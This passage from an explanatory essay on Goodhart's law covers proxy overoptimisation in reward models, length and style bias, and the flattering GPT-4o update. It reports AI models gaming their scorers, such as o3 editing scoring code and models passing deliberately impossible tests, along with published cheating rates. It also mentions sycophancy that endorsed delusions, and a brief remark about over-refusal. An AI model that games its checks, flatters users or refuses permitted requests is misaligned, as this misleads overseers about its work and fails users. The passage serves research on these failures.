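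In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved more general versions, which assume that the error is independent of the goal. If the error has a sufficiently heavy tail and the goal has a much lighter one, the average goal of the selected cases returns to the average for all cases as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, as a normal curve's is, and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal of the selected cases rises without limit. Errors whose frequency halves with each additional point fall between these two results.

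Most of their paper is about training language models. Developers often train a model to earn a high score from a reward model, a second model trained on people's preferences, and penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. This penalty may not help if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. Suppose the model gives one answer in 100,000 that earns a million points by mistake. Its average score rises by 10, although all its other answers are the same as before. If large errors were already fairly common in the original model's answers, producing them slightly more often is a very small change, so the penalty is tiny. With light-tailed errors, the original model would almost never have given such an answer, so the penalty would be large.

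Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two real reward models. Scores for 16,000 answers written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed, although one test on random strings was ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Their search for extreme scores covered only a tiny part of all possible text.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for how selective it is safe to be when using a proxy. They suggest that if the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting less than the top 49 percent may be counterproductive. Safely selecting only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the rule applied to all measures, few tests or job interviews would be worth using.

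But the rule is for errors with heavy tails, and even then it can be far too strict. In one of their own examples, where the goal also follows a power law, the rule would put the limit at about the top one in 256, but the harm begins only around the top one in four million. In the honest contest with normal errors, a correlation of only 0.71 was enough to make it worthwhile to choose one draft from 10,000. An editor needs to know how often large errors occur, which the correlation doesn't show.

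### Strong, weak and benign

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish four outcomes as pressure increases:

- *No Goodhart*: the proxy stays correlated with the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum.
- *Benign*: the correlation fades to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum.
- *Weak*: the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
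- *Strong*: the goal falls to its minimum.

In a paper with Hoang a year earlier, El-Mhamdi had used some of these words differently. There, "weak" means that the correlation goes to zero, and "strong" means that it becomes negative, so that further pressure does harm. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" for a goal that returns to its starting level. The same outcome can therefore have three names.

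| What happens to the goal under pressure | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi | Kwa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising while the correlation fades | Weak | Benign | No special name |
| Rises, then levels off | Weak | Weak | No special name |
| Rises, then falls back to the average | Strong | Weak | Catastrophic |
| Falls to its minimum | Strong | Strong | No special name |

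"Catastrophic" is a misleading word for the third outcome. The selected cases are no worse than average, so the editor has wasted a lot of effort but hasn't harmed anyone. The outcome would be a disaster only if people relied on the selection, for example by assuming that a manual with an extraordinary score must be safe.

These results show that Strathern's claim that every measure fails once it becomes a target, taken literally, is false in two cases. In the honest contest among drafts, the winner keeps getting better however many drafts the editor collects. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the proxy improves.

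Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid the regressional form, because any inexact measure will diverge from the goal at the extremes. But the score doesn't always overstate the goal, and can understate it when the two are not independent.

### Errors that depend on the goal

Majka and El-Mhamdi worked out what happens when the goal and the error are related. If both are normal with an average of zero, the expected goal at a high threshold is roughly

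proxy × (variance of goal + covariance) ÷ (variance of goal + variance of error + 2 × covariance)

The covariance of goal and error is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Suppose the goal has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.25. If they are independent, the expected goal is 80 percent of the score. A covariance of 0.3, where good drafts tend to get positive errors, lowers this to 70 percent. A covariance of −0.3 raises it to 108 percent, so the best-scoring drafts are on average better than their scores.

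Majka and El-Mhamdi prove this for goals that vary more than the errors do, in which case the expected goal always rises with the score. The formula gives a negative result only if the errors vary more than the goal and also have a strong negative correlation with it. In that case, high scores went with low values of the goal before anyone selected for high scores, so the measure was bad from the start and Goodhart's law doesn't apply.

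With other distributions, a measure can work well at first but mislead under stronger optimization. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of the goal and none has a heavy tail. Only middling drafts, whose goal values lie between −1 and 1, have errors, with a standard deviation of 2. The scores of all other drafts are exact. A score of 6 or more is over a million times as likely to come from a lucky middling draft as from an excellent one.

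The paper gives 0 as the limit of the average goal value among drafts that pass, which seems to be a slip. A draft with a goal value of 1 needs a smaller error to pass than one with a value of 0, and this advantage grows with the threshold, so the average moves towards 1. The paper's main point still holds, because the goal value can't rise above the middling range, whereas with independent normal errors it would keep rising with the threshold.

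El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a much worse example, in which more pressure makes the goal worse without limit. Again, the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but extreme errors are slightly more common among worse cases. At a high enough threshold, the selected cases are mostly terrible ones with enormous errors. Checking the measure for bias and typical accuracy at every level of the goal would not reveal the problem.

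Majka and El-Mhamdi found that a lighter error tail can make things worse. In their example, large errors tend to occur where the goal is small, and the goal can't fall below zero. As the threshold rises, the average goal shrinks towards zero. Doubling the threshold divides it by four with one error tail and by eight with a lighter one. The outcome therefore depends on which cases get the large errors as well as on how heavy the tail is.

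Gaming creates this kind of dependence between error and quality. In the contest where the ten weakest writers cheated, the worst drafts had the largest errors. This happened without a heavy tail, because the trick added 4 points and the weakest writers had a reason to use it. The theorems that assume independent errors apply to selection without gaming, so they offer little reassurance once people know how to game their scores.

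A measure can also fail because using it changes what it measures. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system has already shown. They sampled 100,000 versions of the system and scored each on a test that underestimated this drift. Test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with user satisfaction, but the version with the best test score got only 986 points for satisfaction, compared with 56,539 for the most satisfying version. They warn that such a simple simulation isn't compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how badly the top choice can fail even when the measure correlates well with the goal overall.

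### Limiting the pressure

If pressure helps up to a point and then does harm, the obvious remedy is to stop in time. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that this requires limiting how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. They think the strong form is a plausible default for such systems, because people can't write down everything they care about, and a system's errors can grow in any direction its objective leaves out. They also argue that nobody can find the point where harm begins in advance, since that would require knowing the goal that nobody can specify.

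They show more convincingly that we don't know the breaking point than that the strong form is likely. Not knowing how the errors are distributed is no evidence that they have heavy tails. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems they cite apply to particular families of distributions, and Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the reward models they checked. Caution is justified even if the strong form is unlikely, because the harm could be serious and mild pressure might give no warning of it.

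Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, put the problem in terms of information. They imagine a very capable AI system that pursues a fixed objective and judges actions only by their outcomes. The objective is a proxy for what its designer wants. They ask how much the proxy must reveal about the designer's wishes for the system to stay above a chosen level of safety, and they prove a minimum in bits:

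information needed ≥ (1 ÷ attainability) × difficulty of finding a safe outcome

Attainability is the highest chance, among all outcomes, that a capable system could bring about an outcome if it tried. If most plans are impossible, the designer has to describe many acceptable alternatives. The difficulty term grows as the safety level rises further above what the system would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary objective.

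If the safety level is 0.5 on a scale where the best outcome is 1, and an arbitrary objective gives about 0.01, the difficulty term is about 2.3 bits. If no outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs take up. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement would be impossibly large, because describing a single outcome for a system that maintains a company's software might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions. The theorem does not prove this estimate.

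The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. People don't judge outcomes that way, since someone who objects to one blackout will probably object to the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes and argue that grouping would reduce the requirement very little. But they still assume that learning about one group gives no information about the others.

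Their result on limiting capability is more hopeful. They start from the best that a system could do without knowing anything about its surroundings or about what the designer wants. This is usually fairly useless but harmless, like a robot that falls over and stays down. The system then chooses its behaviour to maximise

λ × expected proxy reward − distance from the default behaviour

The number λ sets the pressure. When it is close to zero, the system hardly departs from its default, and when it is very large, the system pursues the proxy almost without restraint. In a result they call Goldilocks' law, Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designer can provide, some proxy within that limit and some level of pressure will do better than the default. The only condition is that some of the equally good default behaviours sometimes turn out better than others.

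The theorem proves only that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, not that every proxy has a safe level or how a designer could find one. The heavy-tailed drafts pose the same problem on a small scale. A threshold of 2 works much better than one of 11, but an editor can't tell this from the scores alone, because the accepted drafts look more impressive as the threshold rises. The editor could find out by testing a few accepted drafts on readers before raising the threshold again. Such testing is easy with boiler instructions, because a bad draft will confuse a few test readers and the editor can go back to the lower threshold, but it is much harder when the first sign of trouble might be a blackout.

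## Preference scores and the length of AI answers

The contests among drafts used invented goal values, so anyone could check how good a winner was. Companies that train chat models don't have goal values to check against, so they rely on scores based on people's preferences. Length affects these scores much as it affects readability grades, but here longer answers usually score better.

### From comparisons to a score

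A chat model begins as a language model that has learned to continue text. Its developers train it on examples of good answers, then collect preferences by asking people to choose the better of two answers to the same question.

The developers use these choices to train a reward model, usually another language model altered to give each answer a single number. Training adjusts it until the difference between two scores predicts which answer people chose:

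chance that people choose A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the chance that a person prefers A is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent if A's score is one point higher and 88 percent if it is two points higher. Because the chance depends only on the difference between the scores, the comparisons show which answer people liked more but not whether either was good.

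The developers then use reinforcement learning to raise the chat model's scores, usually with a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

training reward = reward model's score − λ × drift

λ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the starting model gave a certain answer one time in 100 and the new model always gives it, the KL divergence for that question is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

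As in Page's essay grader, there are two proxies in a row. The reward model's score is a proxy for people's choices, and their choices are a proxy for good answers.

### A gold model in place of people

Researchers had often seen this training go wrong when they pushed it too far, but measuring the damage would have taken many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurement by replacing the human judges with a model. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and stayed fixed throughout. They treated its score as the true quality of an answer.

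The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues used 90 percent of the results to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked them with the gold model.

They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chat model stays the same but writes *n* answers to each question, and the proxy picks one, like the editor choosing among drafts. The other method was reinforcement learning, which changes the chat model itself. For best-of-n, the drift follows directly from the number of answers:

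KL = log(n) − (n − 1) ÷ n

This gives about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed a simple curve when they plotted it against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log(d))

The gold score here is the gain over the starting model, so it begins at zero. α measures how strongly optimisation improves the answers at first, and β measures how quickly that benefit declines. Both differ between the two methods and can change with the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it.

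Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. Choosing from 100 answers gives 1.18, or 94 percent of the peak, and choosing from 60,000 gives 1.16. The gain would fall to zero at about 200 billion answers. A developer who stops somewhat before or after the peak therefore loses little. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further than best-of-n sampling does.

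In the experiments, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have seen steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the form of their best-of-n curve from results with up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with 60,000, and its prediction held.

Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because they only make the goal rise more slowly than the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the initial gap between the two scores to the regressional form and most of the later fall to the extremal form, which they illustrate with answer length. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data. They had seen this in other experiments, where trained models wrote very long answers to questions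 that needed short ones.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A chat model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score. Its gold score still peaked after about the same amount of drift.

In these experiments, the gold score depended on how far the chat model had drifted, whether or not a penalty had slowed the drift. The penalty worked like stopping training early, which limits the damage but doesn't direct the training towards better answers. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

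Collecting fresh comparisons during training should help more. If the drift is split into *k* equal rounds, each with a new reward model, their reinforcement-learning curve predicts an extra gain of β × d × log(k). They derived this from the formula, assuming that each new reward model is as good as the last, and did not test it.

The experiment's main weakness is that it uses a gold model in place of a person. The gold model and the proxies had the same basic design, so they may have shared faults that people would notice. People's choices can also differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The experiment can't detect this kind of failure because it treats the gold score as the truth.

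Later work suggests that the rise and fall is real but hard to predict from ordinary tests. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which people's own preference for the answers fell once the reward passed a certain level. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which the reward model with the best score on RewardBench, a standard test of such models, produced the weakest chat model. Such tests check how well a reward model predicts choices between existing answers, but in training it has to score new ones.

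### How much of the reward was length

Singhal and colleagues studied what changed in chat models' answers as their rewards rose. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences. One came from people comparing long answers to general questions, one from votes on the technical site Stack Exchange, and one from conversations in which a language model wrote a deliberately better and a deliberately worse reply. Answers became longer with all three sets. The table gives lengths in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

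| Preferences | How often the preferred answer was the longer one | Average length before and after training | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 55.7 percent | 100, then 230 | 2 percent |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6 percent | 203, then 257 | 53 percent |
| Conversations | 63.1 percent | 59, then 94 | 27 percent |

To get the last column, they grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each group. For the general questions, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. That second estimate is rough because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. A version with a stronger drift penalty had more overlap in length, and 15 percent of its gain was not due to length.

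People who compared answers to general questions only slightly preferred longer ones. The reward model trained on their choices strongly favored them, with a correlation of 0.72 between length and score among answers to the same question. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the reward models learned. The models learned little from most comparisons, and in those they predicted with confidence, people had usually chosen the longer answer. On general questions, the reward model predicted people's choices 61.5 percent of the time, not much better than always picking the longer answer.

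They also tried a reward that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length ÷ target − 1|

With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of that length earned a reward of 1 and an answer of 78 tokens earned 0.5. On general questions, the model trained with this reward beat the starting model in 56 percent of comparisons, while a model trained on the full reward model did so in 58 percent. On conversations, the figures were 64 and 63 percent, respectively.

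Language models judged these comparisons and may favour long answers themselves, but that can't be the whole explanation. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the selected answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48 percent of comparisons on general questions. The model trained on length alone won more often with shorter answers, of 118 tokens. Training for length apparently changed something else too, perhaps making the answers more descriptive.

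### Correcting AI judges and human votes

AI judges also tend to favor longer answers. AlpacaEval, a popular automatic test, gives a chat model 805 instructions and has a version of GPT-4 compare its answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The model's score is its win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues asked the baseline model to be either concise or detailed. Against its normal answers, its concise answers had a win rate of 22.9 percent and its detailed answers had a win rate of 64.3 percent.

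They corrected the win rate with a regression that predicts the judge's choice from three things:

log-odds of winning = model's advantage + effect of length difference + effect of the instruction

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The regression estimates how much extra length helps a given model, and each further increase counts for less. Dubois and colleagues then calculated what the win rate would have been with no difference in length. After this correction, the baseline model scored 41.9 percent when concise and 51.6 percent when detailed.

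Dubois and colleagues anticipated a loophole in the correction. A developer could cut answers short on the instructions where a model does badly. The regression would then attribute the defeats to the answers' shortness, which would raise the model's score. They reduced this risk by limiting how much of a result the regression can attribute to length.

The corrected ranking was closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open-source ones trained on preferences, which suggests that their developers' methods had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

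The Arena's voters also liked length. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that ran the site, describes a similar correction. LMSYS expanded the regression that produces the rankings to include the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. It divides each difference by the two answers' total, so the gap between 40 and 20 tokens counts for far more than the gap between 520 and 500.

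Length had a coefficient of 0.249, while those for lists, headings and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win about 56 percent of votes between otherwise equal models. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so a correction that covers only one of the two can attribute the other's effect to it.

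| Model | Rank before correction | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |

GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model, and its high rank surprised many people. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a commentary on the model's votes, describes its distinctive style of lists and line breaks, but also notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused slightly too many requests. A user who gets a refusal has a good reason to vote for the other model, so a correction for style should not remove the effect of refusals.

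LMSYS admits that length may correlate with real quality, such as when an answer explains its reasoning. The regression can't separate the effect of the explanation on votes from the effect of length, so it may remove credit that a model deserves. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the correction to emojis and emotional tone because recent models seemed more expressive, but the expanded version has the same limitation.

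### When newer reward models favour short answers

The models in these studies are long out of date, and developers have since tried to remove the bias from their reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including some of the highest-ranked at the time. They used school mathematics problems, whose answers they could lengthen without making them wrong. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer nearly three times as long, at about 477 words.

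A fair reward model should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct one is short or long. An older model from the OpenAssistant project did little better than chance when the answers were similar in length but usually chose the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, too often chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

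The direction of the length bias also depends on the questions. On RewardBench2, which covers a wide range of requests, one of the newer models still tended to score longer answers higher, with a correlation of 0.27 between length and score. Some of this preference may be justified, because an open question often needs more explanation than an arithmetic problem. A single figure for a model's length bias can therefore hide opposite errors on different tasks.

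Fein and colleagues found other biases that length corrections don't address. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. On questions that each reward model could answer correctly by itself, the models preferred, in 24 to 63 percent of cases, a reply that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion.

Style still biases language models that act as judges, too. *Style Outweighs Substance*, presented at a 2025 conference, compared these judges' preferences with more concrete measures of whether a model behaves as intended and found no correlation. Developers who use such judges to show that a new training method works may be measuring its effect on presentation.

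### Penalties, balanced data and limits on drift

The simplest remedy is to subtract something for every token. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) builds this into the reward model by treating its score as a sum:

score = quality + ρ × length

ρ is how much each extra token seems to be worth, judging by the preferences, and the aim is to train the reward model on quality alone. This assumes that a token is worth the same in a short answer as in a long one. If the first 200 tokens improve an answer and the next 800 don't, a single ρ will be wrong for both.

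Singhal and colleagues tested several remedies on their three sets of preferences, and none worked on all of them. Subtracting a penalty for length made training fail on two sets, because the reward stopped rising. Tripling the drift penalty shortened answers to general questions from 230 tokens to 120, close to the original 100. But those answers won only 45 percent of comparisons with answers from the normally trained model. The untrained starting model won 42 percent, so the shorter answers had lost most of the improvement from training.

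The researchers got their best result on the Stack Exchange answers, by removing comparisons from the preference data until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The model trained this way gave answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and they won 57 percent of comparisons with the normally trained model's answers. On the general questions, however, the reward model trained on balanced data was barely better than chance, and on the conversations, balancing hardly changed the correlation between length and score. Balancing works only if the preferences contain something besides length for a reward model to learn.

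Length penalties can work well when the task shows how long an answer should be. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to name the emotions of people in videos. The model learned to list many emotion words, since synonyms were not penalized and each extra word might match the right answer. The researchers then reduced the reward in proportion to the excess, so listing six words when the correct answer had three halved the reward. The long lists disappeared, and the test score fell only from 68.4 to 67.8.

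Answers to open questions have no correct length, but a recent result is encouraging. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average answer of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With a method that rescales rewards, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the model's score on the Arena-Hard-Auto chat test rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Answers grew longer early in training and then shrank again, so training may have first improved them and later removed padding. However, an AI judge assigns the test score, which doesn't show whether other faults grew while length stayed about the same.

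### Where the pressure goes

Lamparth and colleagues looked for such faults. They trained a chat model with 3 billion parameters against one of the newer reward models, using this reward:

training reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens ÷ 100

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four models with each value. At λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens from an answer was worth about 2.7 points.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
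|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer got higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty worked as intended, but the answers became more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only those would have seen no harm. The models trained without a penalty were about as accurate and confident as the starting model, so the penalty caused the change.

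Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They attribute it to correlations between features such as length and confidence, which make a model more likely to use one to gain reward when the other is blocked. Deleting "I'm not entirely sure" shortens an answer and may also raise its score, because reward models already tend to mark down expressions of doubt.

The experiment shows that the penalty made the answers more confident and less accurate, but the extra confidence may not have caused the loss of accuracy. The penalty may also have removed useful reasoning. The result comes from one small chat model and one reward model, and a gentler method might have done less damage. Still, it shows that shorter answers alone are not evidence that a correction worked.

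A penalty on length could in principle also encourage flattery, because explaining to someone why they were wrong takes more words than agreeing with them. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict online and been judged at fault by other users. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average than those that didn't. In the training experiment, however, the length penalty did not significantly increase flattery.

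Statistical corrections can also do well on a test without working in practice. One published method adjusts rewards so that they no longer rise with length. Across all the answers in a set, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But when answers to the *same* question were compared, as they are in training and best-of-n sampling, the four newer reward models preferred shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, this new bias was stronger than the original one. The overall correlation had mixed differences between answers to the same question with differences between questions, some of which need longer answers.

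Lamparth and colleagues prove that this problem goes beyond one badly chosen statistic. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting chat model. All four have the same reward model and the same correction, and no test on a fixed set of answers can tell them apart, even if it includes each answer's true quality. After training, one case succeeds, one improves but acquires a new bias, one swaps one bias for another without improving, and one gets worse because the correction went too far.

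They propose training or selecting answers with the corrected reward and then measuring the results, including features the correction did not target. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward models and found none that reported enough to rule out a substitution. Twelve checked the answers produced under optimisation and found them better, but did not track other biases well enough. Even a careful check covers only the features someone thought to measure.

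Fein and colleagues' method does fairly well on such a check. They find the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separates long answers from short ones, and remove it. With best-of-n sampling, this improved the length-controlled win rate for four of the five reward models. Average accuracy on mathematics problems rose slightly, from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. But when they tried the same approach on the tendency to agree with users, they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with right ones.

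### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the updated model uncritically praised virtually any idea a user had, and even supported delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

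In that first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail a few days later. OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, and the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

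A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret because people may give one to a correct answer or to a pleasant one. Someone who asks whether to quit their job to start a business may enjoy being told that the plan is brilliant, and won't learn for months whether it was. Training on these ratings can therefore teach a model to give pleasant answers over correct ones, even if nobody is trying to game the ratings.

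The checks before release were not independent of that reward. OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those to the old one. The results looked good, but a model that has learned to please users will tend to do well on a test based on ratings, preferences and usage. The company's other tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

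OpenAI's account is candid, but it is the company's own early assessment and gives no figures that would let outsiders check how much the new signal contributed. The company promised to add tests for flattery and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release even when the numbers look good. The second promise is more useful, because a test for flattery would not catch other faults. It also requires managers to trust a few uneasy testers over a favourable result from many users, which they failed to do in April.

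### Choosing which version to submit

In the same spring, critics argued that some companies had privately tested several versions of a model on the Arena and published only the scores they liked. They also said that companies with proprietary models got far more of the Arena's data than open-source developers did, which helped them fit their models to its voters, and that the Arena had retired many models without announcing it. The Arena's operators disputed the criticism.

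Private testing can raise a score even if every version is equally good. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance gives each score an error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 15 points too high on average. A model with a real lead of 15 points on the Arena's scale wins only about 52 percent of votes, but small leads can matter in a crowded ranking. In the 2024 figures that LMSYS published, five models shared sixth place.

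This is the regressional form again, and fresh votes after release would correct it if the score starts from zero and the released version is the one that was tested. But if the ten versions differ in style, the company will also tend to choose the one whose style voters like best. Fresh votes won't remove that advantage, because the new voters will probably have the same tastes. Testing several versions before a release is also ordinary product development, and a company can do it without meaning to mislead anyone. A reader who knew that ten versions had competed could allow for about 15 points of luck, which is why the critics objected to undisclosed testing.

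## AI systems that exploit their scorers

Preference scores depend on what people like, so a model can raise them with flattery or length. For programming, developers can instead use a program that runs the model's code and tests whether it works. These tests need no human judgement, so flattery doesn't affect them, and they can score the huge number of attempts that reinforcement learning requires. But a test suite covers only what its writers thought of, so a model can sometimes get a high score without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking.

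OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known early case, a program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it, and OpenAI assumed that the points would reflect how well a player raced. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there to hit them repeatedly. Although it crashed into other boats, caught fire, went the wrong way and did not finish the course, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

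The program did not break the rules of the game. Points along the way can make a task easier to learn, but here they made circling the best strategy (DeepMind, 2020), as it would also have been for a person who cared only about points.

### Passing tests without solving the task

A coding model has more ways to raise its score because it can read files and run commands on the computer where it works. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 a range of software and research tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that in some runs, o3 changed the scoring code or found the answer the scorer used for comparison.

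On METR's broad set of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs. On a smaller set of AI research tasks, it cheated in about 30 percent of runs, and on one of those tasks it cheated in every run. METR suspects that o3 cheated more on the research tasks because it could see the whole scoring program, though those tasks may also have been harder. People who did METR's tasks earned more money for better scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

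METR looked for cheating by checking unusually high scores and by having another language model read the records of each run. People then reviewed the suspicious cases. On runs by an older model, the score check found three cases and the language model found four, but only two were the same. Each method missed at least one case that the other found, so METR thinks its published rates may be well below the true ones.

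*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes cheating easier to identify by using tests that no correct program can pass. One problem asks for a program that counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have equal numbers of even and odd digits. Between 10 and 20, the only such numbers divisible by 3 are 12 and 18, so the correct answer is 2, but the altered test expects 3. A program that passes must therefore have departed from the instructions.

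Zhong and colleagues told the models to follow the written instructions where the tests disagreed with them. OpenAI's GPT-5 still passed 76 percent of the altered problems from large software projects, but only 2.9 percent of the altered short problems. On another version of the short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time with a loosely worded prompt and 1 percent with one that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. The same change in prompt lowered o3's rate from over 85 percent to 33 percent.

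The models sometimes cheated because they had no honest way to finish. When Zhong and colleagues let them refer a faulty task to a person, GPT-5's cheating on one set of large-project problems fell from 54 to 9 percent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes experiments in which 20,111 agents had such an option from the start and could write "ABORT" and report a faulty test.

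Hiding the tests from the models almost eliminated successful cheating, but the models also solved fewer of the unaltered problems. The tests are useful as well as easy to game, like sentence length in the Navy's formula.

*SpecBench* (2026) uses a method similar to the audit tests in schools. It gives coding agents one set of tests to work with and holds back a second set, which checks whether the same features work together. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between the two pass rates grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code. *SpecBench* treats this gap as a measure of reward hacking, but it may also include honest failures, because a programmer can get every part right and still join them incorrectly.

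### Why published rates disagree

By late 2026, several organisations were publishing cheating rates for current models. *CheatBench* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, covers ten kinds of task, including coding, mathematical research and office work. Gray Swan, a security company, tests models in 25 scenarios. The blogger peralice (2026) published a third set of figures on the forum LessWrong, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The CheatBench rates in the table come from IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, and Gray Swan's come from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

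| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan | peralice's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 percent | 4.1 percent | About 30 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | — | 4.1 percent | About 10 percent |
| Grok | 78 percent | 50.9 percent (Grok 4.7) | — |
| Gemini | 75 percent | 62.8 percent (3.8 Flash) | — |

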